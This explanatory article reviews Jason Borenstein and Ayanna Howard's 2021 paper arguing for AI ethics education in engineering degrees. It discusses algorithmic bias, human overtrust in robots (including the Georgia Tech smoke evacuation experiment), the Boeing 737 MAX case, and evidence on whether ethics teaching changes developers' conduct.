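# Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard on AI ethics education for engineers

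## The 2021 paper and its argument that the problem starts with people

AI ethics education teaches people who build or use artificial intelligence to recognise how it affects others and to reason about those effects. It can be a separate course, a few sessions inside a programming course, or training at work. It draws heavily on engineering ethics, which universities taught long before machine learning became a public concern.

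In the short paper *Emerging challenges in AI and the need for AI ethics education* (2021), the philosopher Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ayanna Howard argue that technical degrees should give AI ethics a much larger place. They say future AI developers should face ethical questions throughout their training, because the harms of AI start with the people who design the systems, and better data or algorithms alone will not fix that.

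The paper takes up five pages in the first issue of *AI and Ethics*. The journal labelled it an opinion paper and accepted it in July 2020, eight days after submission. It appeared online that autumn and in print in 2021. Borenstein was one of the journal's founding editors, according to a Georgia Tech profile. The paper has no new data, so it is best read as a position statement by two people who knew the subject well, and the evidence for its factual claims has to come from other sources.

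### The authors

Borenstein has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Miami. His CV on Georgia Tech's website shows that his early articles dealt with how lay people, and courts in particular, can judge experts' claims. In July 2006 he became director of Georgia Tech's graduate research ethics programs, where he oversaw training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR), meaning the norms of honest and careful research.

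In March 2023, Borenstein became a program director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), handling grants for work on ethical research. The appointment was for one year, according to Georgia Tech's *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D., appointed as Program Director for Ethical and Responsible Research* (2023), but he seems to have stayed longer. The University of Maine's *NSF Ethical and Responsible Research Program Webinar, October 2* advertised a talk by him as an NSF program director on a Wednesday, so the year was probably 2024. NSF's *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)* page, which mentions a July 2025 policy notice, also lists him as a contact. NSF has since archived that page, and it is unclear whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

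Howard came to ethics from building robots. She began her career at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to her official Spelman College biography, and later chaired Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing. She also co-founded Zyrobotics, which makes educational and therapeutic technology for children with special needs. In 2021 she moved to Ohio State University, where she was dean of engineering. On June 5, 2026, interim provost Trevor Brown told colleagues in *College of Engineering leadership announcement* that she was leaving to lead Spelman, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. Spelman College (2026) gave August 1 as her first day as president. In November she discussed her new book, *Rebooting the Machines*, on PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026).

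By 2020, Borenstein and Howard had worked together at Georgia Tech for some years, on grants about bias and trust in AI and on articles about people who rely on robots too much.

### The argument, premise by premise

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a decision, including a technical one, has an ethical side. It comes before moral reasoning, since people can't deliberate about a question they haven't noticed. "Professional mindset" is Borenstein and Howard's term for developers seeing ethical questions as part of their own job. They also reject the claim that technology is "value neutral", meaning that a tool has no moral character until somebody uses it well or badly. On that view, the designer is responsible only for whether the tool works, and everything else is up to the user.

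Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI already harms people.
2. Fixing the data, the algorithms and the outputs is necessary but not sufficient.
3. The root of the problem is human fallibility, and nobody regularly asks developers to examine their own biases and values.
4. Design choices carry values.
5. Developers often think that ethics is someone else's job.
6. Education can change this, so universities should revise it.

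Few people would now dispute that AI harms some people. Borenstein and Howard are concerned about algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. They are also concerned about overtrust, which means relying on a machine to do more than it can or believing it will prevent harm that it cannot prevent.

Engineers can repair a biased system by changing the data, for instance by adding examples of people whom the training set mostly left out. They can also change the algorithm to penalize unequal error rates during training, or adjust only the outputs, for instance by moving the score at which the system approves a loan. Borenstein and Howard think developers should do this work. But somebody has to decide which groups to compare, which errors matter and when the result is good enough, and a team that never thought of a group will not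 test how the system treats that group.

The argument moves from code to people on the premise that developers are fallible and that nobody regularly asks them to examine their biases and values. The second part of this premise is more informative, because people are fallible in every profession, including those with good safety records. It is also partly a claim about universities and employers, who could ask developers to do this but mostly don't.

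Some research supports the idea that developers leave ethics to others. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who create human-like AI, describes researchers and engineers who struggle to explain the wider ethical effects of their work. It also criticises universities for putting "ethical" AI and "technical" AI in separate departments, and cites earlier research in which computer science undergraduates believed that neither their training nor the job market rewards ethics. That belief fits Borenstein and Howard's picture of a missing mindset, but the students may simply be right about the job market.

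The conclusion also needs teaching to change what developers do. None of the other premises can supply that, however true they are.

### Two design choices that carry values

Borenstein and Howard illustrate the claim about values with a dating app that asks for each user's gender and offers two options. To a programmer this is a field in a form, but a non-binary user has to give a false answer or go elsewhere. If the app uses the field to decide who sees whom, the false answer affects every match. The team may not have been hostile and may just not have thought of other options, which makes the case a good illustration of missing moral sensitivity.

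Their other example is the choice between false positives and false negatives in medical imaging. A false positive is an alarm about a healthy patient, and a false negative is a missed disease. Software that looks for tumours typically gives each scan a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more tumours but frightens more healthy people. For a given system, nobody can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold without risking more of the other. Someone who thinks technology is value neutral could call the app's problem an ordinary defect and say that adding a third option makes it neutral again, but no choice of threshold removes this trade-off.

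Deciding when the software should raise an alarm requires a value judgement. Suppose it puts the probability of a tumour at *p*. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed tumour. Raising the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not raising it has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Raising the alarm is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed tumour is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 5%. The right ratio depends on how dangerous a biopsy is, how treatable the cancer is and how much weight a person gives to months of needless fear, so the scans alone can't settle it. Leaving the threshold at 50%, a common default in classification software, treats the two errors as equally bad.

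This seems to be the stronger example, since no threshold setting is neutral. But it doesn't show that the developer should choose the setting, because doctors, patients and regulators have better claims to decide how bad a missed tumour is. The developer has to notice that the threshold is a moral choice and bring it to them.

### The comparison with the Hippocratic Oath

Borenstein and Howard compare the commitment they want from AI developers to the Hippocratic Oath, the ancient pledge by which doctors promise to act for the good of the sick. The comparison illustrates the professional mindset well, because a good doctor does not think harm to a patient concerns only the hospital's ethics committee.

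The comparison is a weaker guide to how a profession gets that mindset. Medicine enforces its promises through licences that a board can take away and through malpractice suits. Other branches of engineering have legally binding standards and licence examinations, as *I Hadn't Thought About That* points out. Most people who write AI software have no licence. Doctors also usually meet their patients, while a developer's work belongs to an employer, who passes it on to strangers.

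Software engineering also has a pledge. Herkert, Borenstein and Miller (2020), in *The Boeing 737 MAX*, cite a 1997 software engineering code under which engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe. They add that the codes of all the major engineering societies put public safety first, and that the law often cannot enforce them.

Borenstein and Howard doubt whether the many published statements of AI principles change practice. They also warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation advertises its principles to look responsible but carries on as before. An oath for AI developers would raise the same doubt, because no licensing board would enforce it.

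### Whether the root is the engineer or the employer

A reader could accept nearly all of this and still think Borenstein and Howard are wrong about where the problem starts. Companies set the deadlines, decide what ships and promote the people who ship it. The law determines what companies are accountable for. If these things constrain engineers more than their own attitudes do, an engineer with more moral sensitivity will notice more ethical problems but still change very little.

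Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Borenstein's own work on the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of an old airliner that Boeing built to keep up with a rival from Airbus. Its larger engines sat higher and farther forward on the wings, which could push the nose up into a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which forced the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one. In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor malfunctioned, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

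Herkert and colleagues recount that people inside Boeing had seen problems. In a 2015 email, an engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor. In 2016 the company's chief technical pilot wrote that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. After the crashes, another engineer filed an internal ethics complaint accusing managers of blocking a system that might have caught the sensor errors. Managers had allegedly rejected any design change that would prolong certification or require more pilot training. Outside scrutiny was also limited, since by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work. In December 2018 the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, fifteen more of the planes would crash over the fleet's 45-year life, but it did not ground them until after the second crash.

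So the problem was not a lack of moral sensitivity, or at least not everywhere. In *Leadership, Engineering and Ethical Clashes at Boeing*, Englehardt, Werhane and Newton (2021) similarly use the case to argue that some disasters come from complex organisational circumstances rather than deliberate wrongdoing. *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* groups the MAX with the loss of two space shuttles, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and General Motors' faulty ignition switches, all of which seem to have happened partly because organisations failed to act on safety concerns that employees had raised.

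The best reply begins with engineers' own judgements, which were part of what went wrong. Boeing's safety analysis underestimated how far MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail, did not account for the system activating repeatedly, and understated the danger if it failed. A former Boeing engineer has described pressure on the certification and analysis engineers to treat changes to the plane as minor. Such pressure works only if enough people go along with it, and that depends partly on what they think their job is.

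Herkert and colleagues do not conclude that ethics teaching is pointless. They want engineers to have a stronger voice inside large organisations, they want professional societies to do more, and they want engineering courses to pay more attention to moral courage. Moral courage is a different thing from moral sensitivity. The engineer who sent the 2015 email had noticed the problem and said so. What he or she needed next was a way to press the point and somebody with power to back it. Teaching people to notice harms that they then cannot prevent may even have a cost of its own: Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022), in *Repentance as Rebuke*, explore betrayal and moral injury in safety engineering in connection with the regulator's approval of the MAX. (Moral injury is the lasting distress of having taken part in, or failed to stop, something one believes to be wrong.)

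Self-driving cars raise a harder version of the problem, because good conduct by each company may not be enough. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, argue that ethicists had focused too much on the single vehicle and its dilemmas. They want analysis at the "system level", meaning both the mix of cars, pedestrians and animals on a road and the wider network of manufacturers, regulators, police and consumers. In one of their scenarios, two cars from rival makers run exactly side by side in heavy traffic, one trying to leave the highway and the other trying to join it. Even conscientious engineers at either company could not settle which car should give way, because both cars have to follow the same rule. The paper rates the chance of early voluntary standards as "vanishingly small" because the companies compete so fiercely.

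Yet Borenstein and colleagues also hold individual engineers responsible. They draw on "The Rules", a set of principles written by a group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists. Under these principles, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a computing system shares moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects, and can act responsibly only by making a reasonable effort to consider the social and technical systems around it. The argument for holding developers to this standard is that they know the details of the system and so can predict its behaviour better than most outsiders. When the three wrote, they knew of no law setting a minimum standard of testing for the more automated cars, so much depended on what developers chose to test. Borenstein and colleagues called laws requiring more rigorous testing overdue.

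Engineering ethicists call these two levels microethics and macroethics. As *In Our Own Little World* explains Herkert's usage, microethics covers individual engineers and the inner workings of the profession, while macroethics covers the profession's collective responsibility to society. The premise about human fallibility is mostly microethics, and Borenstein's two papers with Herkert and Miller are largely about macroethics. Howard did not co-write those papers, so they are evidence of Borenstein's views but not of hers.

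Together, these studies make it hard to call human fallibility *the* root of the problem. It is one cause among several, and at Boeing it was probably not the main one. More ethics education can still be worthwhile, since a cause doesn't have to be the deepest one to be worth treating. But a course that only helped engineers notice their own biases would have taught whoever wrote the 2015 email very little they didn't already know.

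## Bias and overtrust as reasons to teach ethics

The two harms that most concern Borenstein and Howard are algorithmic bias and overtrust. Bias is a fault in what a system does to people, whoever is using it, whereas overtrust is a fault in how people rely on a system. People can overtrust an unbiased system, and a biased system does less damage if its users check its output.

Bias also has to be systematic. Software that misses one tumour in twenty among men and one in five among women with the same disease is biased. Software that misses one in ten, whoever the patient is, may be bad, but it isn't biased in this sense.

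Overtrust also has a narrower meaning than relying on a machine and regretting it. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, take the idea from research on factory automation and add that overtrusting a robot also puts the user at greater risk. Their examples involve robotic exoskeletons, which are powered frames worn to help with walking or other movements. A parent might let a child climb a jungle gym in one, wrongly believing that it can prevent a fall. Or patients might overexert themselves because the device seems to have restored an ability they had lost.

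Elsewhere the same three authors say that people overtrust a machine when they underestimate how likely it is to fail or how bad a failure would be. Someone who knows that a robot fails once in a hundred times and has good reason to accept that risk has not overtrusted it, even if it then fails.

The 2021 paper mentions a false arrest in Detroit that seems to have involved both bias and overtrust. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a watch theft he had no part in, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's security camera to his driver's licence photo. Many such systems have shown bias by making more false matches for Black faces than for white ones. Detectives then overtrusted the match, treating it as much stronger evidence than it was. Their main check was to show a set of photos to a security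 contractor who had only watched the same video.

An example with invented numbers shows how bias and overtrust interact. Suppose the software produces a false match for 1% of innocent white men and 5% of innocent Black men. If officers catch four in five false matches, the rates fall to 0.2% and 1%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. If they check nothing, the gap is 4 points. Overtrust therefore harms both groups, but it does more harm to the group the software already treats worse.

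### Where bias comes from

The paper's other main case is a health-care algorithm that referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. American hospitals used it to choose patients for programs for people with complex needs. It ranked patients by the likely cost of their care, a convenient proxy for illness because sick people usually cost more and the billing records already exist. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

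The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs quite well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. This is good evidence for Borenstein and Howard's view that bias is partly a problem of what developers notice. The developers needed to ask whether cost means the same thing for every group of patients, and a programmer could easily have treated that question as outside the job.

Howard and Borenstein had already collected many smaller cases in *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations* (2017). A passport system wrongly told an applicant of Asian descent that his eyes were closed. Several carmakers acknowledged that women had more trouble than men with their cars' speech recognition. In a beauty contest judged by algorithms, with entrants from over 100 countries, 36 of the 44 winners were white. Howard and Borenstein think bias mostly gets in unnoticed, when somebody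 decides where to get the images, who should label them or what the right answer looks like. They do not accuse the engineers of introducing it on purpose.

They also accept that treating groups differently can be fair, and give the example of charging teenage drivers more for insurance. To help distinguish such cases from bias, they suggest that the people responsible should acknowledge the difference openly, present evidence for it and let those affected examine the reasons. The bias they worry about tends to fail the first condition because nobody knows it is there.

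Howard and Borenstein's argument that search engines do more than reflect society is weaker than it looks. Some people defend search engines by saying that pictures of nurses show mostly women because about 90% of American nurses are women. Howard and Borenstein reply that women made up 34% of practising American physicians in 2015, so this defence can't explain why searches for "doctor" returned significantly more pictures of men. But if the pictures matched that percentage, they would still show about twice as many men as women. The search engine exaggerates the imbalance only if women appear in clearly less than 34% of the pictures. Even if the results do reflect society accurately, statistics can't determine whether they should.

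The article then discusses robots that did not yet exist in the form it describes. A police robot with limited computing power can't watch everyone in a crowd equally closely, so its developers might have it use profiling to choose whom to watch, as human officers sometimes do. A self-driving car that can't avoid a crash may have to put somebody in harm's way, and a medical robot may have to choose between treating a child and treating an older adult. These cases are speculative, but the police robot shows how the obvious solution to a technical problem can be discriminatory.

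Most of what Howard and Borenstein ask of designers is practical. They want designers to involve the people whom the technology will affect, and they want buyers, such as a city considering a police robot, to demand proof that this happened. They want teams from several disciplines, including people with training in recognising implicit bias (prejudice that a person isn't aware of). They want robots that can explain their decisions. They also propose two kinds of test:

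- Change only the person's race in the input and see whether the decision changes.
- Compare the decisions and the quality of care that patients of different races or genders actually receive.

The health-care algorithm would have passed the first test, because race was not among its inputs. The second test could have revealed the bias if somebody had compared equally ill patients. Developers who knew only the first test might have declared the system fair in good faith, so knowing which test suits which problem seems at least as useful as good intentions.

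Howard and Borenstein are less hopeful about changing people's attitudes. They say that encouraging people to recognise their implicit biases may not change how they behave, and that workplace programs to reduce bias have had mixed success. They write that one can't necessarily expect roboticists to change how they see the world, but one can hold them accountable for how their attitudes affect their designs. This is in tension with the 2021 paper's complaint that nobody regularly asks developers to examine their own biases, since more self-examination may not help much if it often fails to change behaviour. The two positions are compatible if ethics teaching focuses mainly on effects, such as who was missing from the data and what the system does to them.

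Borenstein and Howard also found a case in which a familiar human bias did not seem to extend to robots. Designers often give humanoid robots a gender, through a name, a voice or a body shape, to make people more willing to accept them. In *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), Bryant, Borenstein and Howard tested whether people trust a robot less when its apparent gender doesn't match the stereotype for its job. They found no significant effect. People's expectations of the robot's competence at the job predicted their trust better than the robot's gender or their own. The result suggests that developers should test for a bias instead of assuming it, though it doesn't prove that robot gender never matters.

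### The robot in the smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from an experiment at Georgia Tech by Paul Robinette, Howard, the roboticist Alan Wagner and two others. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the team recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

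Once the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The door the volunteer had used to enter the building had exit signs over it.

In the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 people followed the robot, although half of them had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up studies of different failures. For some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them still did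 not leave the way they had come. Of all 42 volunteers, 95% either followed the robot or stayed beside it.

The result is striking, but only 13 people saw the robot fail in the main experiment. Even if one in five people like them would normally refuse to follow it, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow. It is also debatable whether following the robot to the back exit was a mistake. The hallway was full of smoke, the robot was labeled for emergency use, and it might have had information about a closer exit. The dark room is a much clearer case of overtrust, but very few people faced it.

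Results from virtual experiments look quite different. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes one in which people took part remotely. In some versions a single robot offered to lead the person all the way out, and in others a series of robots each pointed the way to the next. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake beforehand, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The percentages that followed the robot were:

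| Situation | One robot leads the way | Several robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Mistake, crowd | under 12% | 3% |

In the real building, 13 out of 13 people followed the robot in the smoke. That robot stood and pointed, so the closest comparison is probably the 19% of people who followed pointing robots after a mistake. Wagner also mentions another team's simulated evacuation, in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of people to follow it.

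Nobody knows exactly why these figures differ so much. The Georgia Tech team suspected that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may rely on a robot more when they feel in real danger, perhaps because it lets them hand over responsibility. If so, virtual experiments underestimate overtrust. But people in a university study may also assume that the researchers wouldn't let a robot lead them into a fire. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, cite a study whose participants obeyed a robot partly because they were excited to be in an experiment and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. If participants in Georgia Tech's smoke experiment saw their robot the same way, the experiment partly measured their trust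 in the university.

A staged emergency can show that people are capable of following a robot they have just seen fail. It is better evidence than a questionnaire because people have to act, but it can't show how many would follow the robot in a real fire. As Wagner says, researchers can't put participants in real danger, participants know they are in a study, and word that the emergency is fake can spread quickly around a campus. He reports "mixed results" from physical experiments that tried to confirm the findings of virtual ones.

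### What parents and clinicians say

For the 2018 survey, Borenstein and colleagues asked parents about exoskeletons for children with disabilities that affect movement. They advertised it in Facebook groups and received 97 usable responses within two days in January 2017. One question was how much parents would trust their child "to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs" while wearing an exoskeleton. About 53% said they would typically trust the child, 9% would trust the child completely, and 22% had some concern but would still trust the child. The other 16% were somewhat or very concerned. Yet one manufacturer, Ekso Bionics, warned that its devices were not for climbing stairs.

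The authors see significant potential for overtrust in these answers. They acknowledge, however, that the question was about trust in the child, so a parent could answer "typically trust" because the child is careful. They suggest that parents may accept greater risks when thinking of the child and the machine together than of the child alone. But they did not ask parents how much they trust the same child on the stairs without the exoskeleton, so their questionnaire cannot show this.

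The sample is also unusual. Three quarters of the respondents were men, about two thirds had an advanced degree, and 75% said their child had already used a robotic exoskeleton, a high figure for such expensive equipment. The speed of the responses surprised the authors, who attributed it to social media and established networks of parents. That may be right, but some respondents may not have been who they said they were.

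A 2020 follow-up, *Trust and Pediatric Exoskeletons*, compared parents with clinicians, who might be expected to know the devices' limits better. In it, Borenstein, Mahajan and colleagues caution that surveys may give only a limited picture of what people really think and how they will behave. Evacuation research supports this caution. Wagner and his co-workers found that people's recorded movements often conflicted with what they said they had done. Parents who have never faced the situation have to predict what they would do, which is probably harder than remembering.

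The surveys are useful for finding out which risks parents have not thought about. For instance, 27 respondents expected their child to try climbing in the exoskeleton and 16 expected jumping. But the surveys are poor evidence of how common overtrust is.

### Evidence from more recent systems

Later experiments suggest that the concern was justified, at least for some kinds of decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, then gave them a second opinion from an artificial agent. The agent disagreed at random, yet people reversed their judgements in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the agent was a physical robot or a figure on a screen, which suggests that the evacuation result did not depend on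 the robot being physically present.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from 2025, offers evidence against overtrust. Participants made ethical decisions in military scenarios with advice from either an AI system or a human. Those with the AI adviser often doubted that it understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following it blindly. When they agreed with it, they gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

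The results may differ because people defer to machines about facts, such as who is in a picture, but resist them about values. The studies also measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people changed their answers, while the military participants explained themselves in writing, and people may not notice when they defer to a machine. Research on robots that assist older adults has the same weakness. Gul and colleagues reviewed studies from 2013 to 2024 and found that most relied on what people said about their own trust, took place in laboratories and often recruited healthy older adults without age-related disabilities. None of this work examines everyday chatbot use, so it supports the worry about today's most common AI systems only indirectly.

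### From the two problems to teaching

Borenstein and Howard conclude that both developers and users need education. Developers need it because they make the choices that introduce bias, and because they can foresee how people might rely too much on a system. Users need it because developers can't supervise what happens after a sale.

One of their examples is a therapy chatbot. Someone in distress might assume that it will recognise an emergency and call for help, as a human therapist would, when it has no way of doing so. Another is the "off-label" use of medical AI, a term borrowed from the practice of prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators have not approved it for. A hospital might use software developed with adults' scans on children. The software could be accurate and fair for adults but neither for children, so overtrust creates a bias problem that the developer never had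 a chance to test for.

In the evacuation experiment, some volunteers followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. This is evidence against the simplest kind of user education, telling people that a machine is unreliable. Practice might work better than a warning, such as letting drivers experience an automated car's failures in a simulator before they use it on the road, but the experiment did not test any training.

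The case for teaching developers is stronger, because they can change the machine before anyone has to decide whether to trust it. Howard has mostly described the remedy as a change to the machine. After the evacuation study, she told Georgia Tech that robots that evoke trust should also be able to reduce it when trusting them would harm people. In a 2020 keynote abstract on Robohub, a robotics news site, she proposed that researchers find out when overtrust occurs, model it and then build systems whose behavior counteracts it. A car could, for instance, warn its driver before a junction it may not handle well.

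This is partly an engineering problem, but it also involves a moral choice much like the one about the tumour threshold. Many people who hear a fire alarm stay where they are, so Wagner wants evacuation robots to behave like authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures. The same features would make people more likely to follow a robot that is wrong. How forceful the robot should be depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many people would otherwise stay in the building. Its developers would have to think of both factors before they could ask for the figures.

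## What Borenstein and Howard want taught, and whether such teaching works

Borenstein and Howard make three proposals for technical degrees:

- Courses on algorithms should cover ethical design. This includes FEAT (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, a grouping that the NSF uses for research on computing) and participatory design, which means designing a system together with the people it will affect.
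- Data science courses should teach the ethics of acquiring data alongside the methods for analysing it, and students should practise on real data sets.
- Ethics lessons should recur in many courses, technical ones included. Educators call this ethics across the curriculum.

They also call for interdisciplinary teaching teams, which makes sense because few people are expert in both machine learning and moral philosophy.

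Participatory design could have prevented the problem with the dating app, since a non-binary user would probably have objected at once. But the team would have had to think of inviting such a person, which itself takes some moral sensitivity. Participatory design also does little good if the company has already settled the design.

The argument for using real data sets is that a tidy practice file doesn't show where its records came from. With real data, students can ask who collected it, whether the people in it consented, and who is missing. A student who has only seen clean tables has had little practice asking the kind of question that the health-care algorithm's developers missed.

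### A regression lesson that also teaches disparate impact

Borenstein and Howard suggest that a lesson on linear regression could also teach disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral selects one group at a much lower rate than another. Linear regression predicts one quantity from others by fitting a straight line, or its equivalent when there are several inputs. Students might use it to predict job applicants' performance from their experience and test scores, then select everyone above a cutoff. They would check how far the predictions are from the truth, as in an ordinary lesson, and also compare the rates at which the model selected applicants from different groups.

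Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this model fails. It would have to select at least 40 people from the first group to pass.

The ratio is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for sample size or for people who never applied. Hiring 3 of 10 from the first group and 5 of 10 from the second also gives 0.6, but one more hire from the first group would raise that to 0.8. An employer could also pass by cutting the second group's hires from 50 to 37, which would help nobody in the first group.

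Most importantly, the ratio doesn't account for who could do the job well. Suppose exactly 30 people in the first group and 50 in the second could, and the model selects exactly those 80. It has made no mistakes, but the ratio is still 0.6. To judge whether that is fair, students need to know things they can't learn from the regression, including why fewer people in the first group qualify and whether "doing the job well" means anything more than pleasing a prejudiced supervisor.

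Harvard has taught a similar lesson. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a session in a machine learning course that began with theories of wrongful discrimination and a case in which an employer's hiring results correlated with race. Students then discussed why formal definitions of fairness can conflict. For homework, they designed a hiring algorithm to reduce disparate impact and defended their choices.

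### Howard's course and the self-driving bus

One of the 2021 paper's two examples from Georgia Tech is an AI ethics course that Howard created for the online master's degree in computer science. Because it is a separate course, it is a better example of the content Borenstein and Howard want taught than of teaching ethics across the curriculum.

In *How to teach ethics to the next generation of AI builders*, Howard proposes teaching ethics within technical lessons. A class on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, could examine the role of embeddings in hate speech on social media. She compares AI developers with civil engineers, who design a bridge for a particular river and its traffic. She also wants employers to require continuing education in ethical AI, as doctors and nurses must keep studying to stay in practice. This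 would reach developers who graduated before anyone offered them such a course.

The other example is a role-play for undergraduates. In the version that Borenstein, Meng and colleagues (2019) published as *Role Play Scenario*, a company wants to test a fleet of driverless buses downtown for a year. A committee of stakeholders must recommend whether the city should take part. The company promises fewer accidents and expects savings, partly because the city would no longer pay drivers. City officials like the economic case, but their main duty on the committee is to protect the public.

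The scenario cites a government figure that the "critical reason" for about 94% of car crashes is connected to the driver. Students could question, for example, whether driverless buses would therefore prevent nearly all crashes, since software also makes mistakes, including some that a human driver wouldn't make.

Bemidji State University reviewed the exercise in December 2021 and thought it would suit courses on networking, computer vision or cyber security, but warned that it can take up to two hours of class time. The exercise is no substitute for participatory design, because a student playing a bus driver has to guess what a bus driver would say.

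Ben Shapiro, Borenstein and three colleagues reported on teaching ethics through role-play in *Using Role-Play to Scale the Integration of Ethics Across the Computer Science Curriculum*, presented at a computing education conference in 2021. Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching postsecondary students about the ethics of artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that role-play improves students' understanding of ethics and their engagement with it. But a good classroom discussion doesn't show that the same students will speak up at work.

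### Who designs the courses

In 2021 Borenstein became principal investigator of a three-year project on who gets a say in what computing students learn about ethics. He shared the project with the computer scientists Ellen Zegura and Charles Isbell, and the NSF funded it with a $398,288 grant. According to Georgia Tech, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people received just over 15% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science and under 4% of doctorates. The team planned to ask minority faculty what they taught and what they thought students should learn, then write sample syllabuses and measure whether these changed students' views of the field. Borenstein hoped more material on social justice might also persuade some students to stay in computing.

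A survey that seems to have come out of this project reached 318 US computing teachers between December 2022 and April 2023. Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, had hoped to compare teachers of colour and those at minority-serving institutions with white teachers elsewhere, but too few responded to answer this question, which had motivated the project. They did find that teachers rarely consider an author's background when choosing readings, and they want teachers to do so, particularly for first-person accounts of harm. That seems sensible if the aim is to learn how a system affects people unlike its developers, but the survey didn't test whether such readings teach students more.

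In line with the call for interdisciplinary teams, 72% of respondents thought a team from several disciplines would teach computing ethics best. The results also suggest that teachers share some of the attitudes that Borenstein and Howard criticise in developers. Among those who had never taught ethics, 46% said that other courses should cover it, and 57% said their own courses had too little room for it. Only one person called ethics irrelevant to computing.

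### Whether teaching changes conduct

A course can improve students' awareness of ethical problems, their reasoning about those problems or their behaviour. A developer who notices a bias and writes a good essay about it must still act on it to make anyone safer.

Recent evidence on awareness and reasoning is fairly positive. Wang and Yi (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop semantic learning analytics*, tested 90 science and engineering graduate students before and after an online module. Afterwards, the students scored higher on a knowledge test, identified more of the ethical issues in a written scenario and proposed better solutions. However, the study had no control group, and students answered questions about the same scenario both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Wang and Yi did not measure moral motivation or conduct.

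Harvard's program, in which philosophers teach one or two sessions of each participating computer science course, also had good reviews. Grosz and colleagues report that in every one of the 14 pilot courses, more than 80% of surveyed students found the sessions interesting. In all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. This is useful evidence that students won't resent the lessons, but it doesn't show that the lessons change their behaviour.

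The best-known experiment on software developers' decisions is less encouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to take code home on a personal hard drive, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

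The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. But this doesn't show that it had no effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and even this gap wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company. And because reading a code once is a much weaker intervention than the repeated lessons Borenstein and Howard propose, the experiment is better evidence against handing out a code than against teaching ethics.

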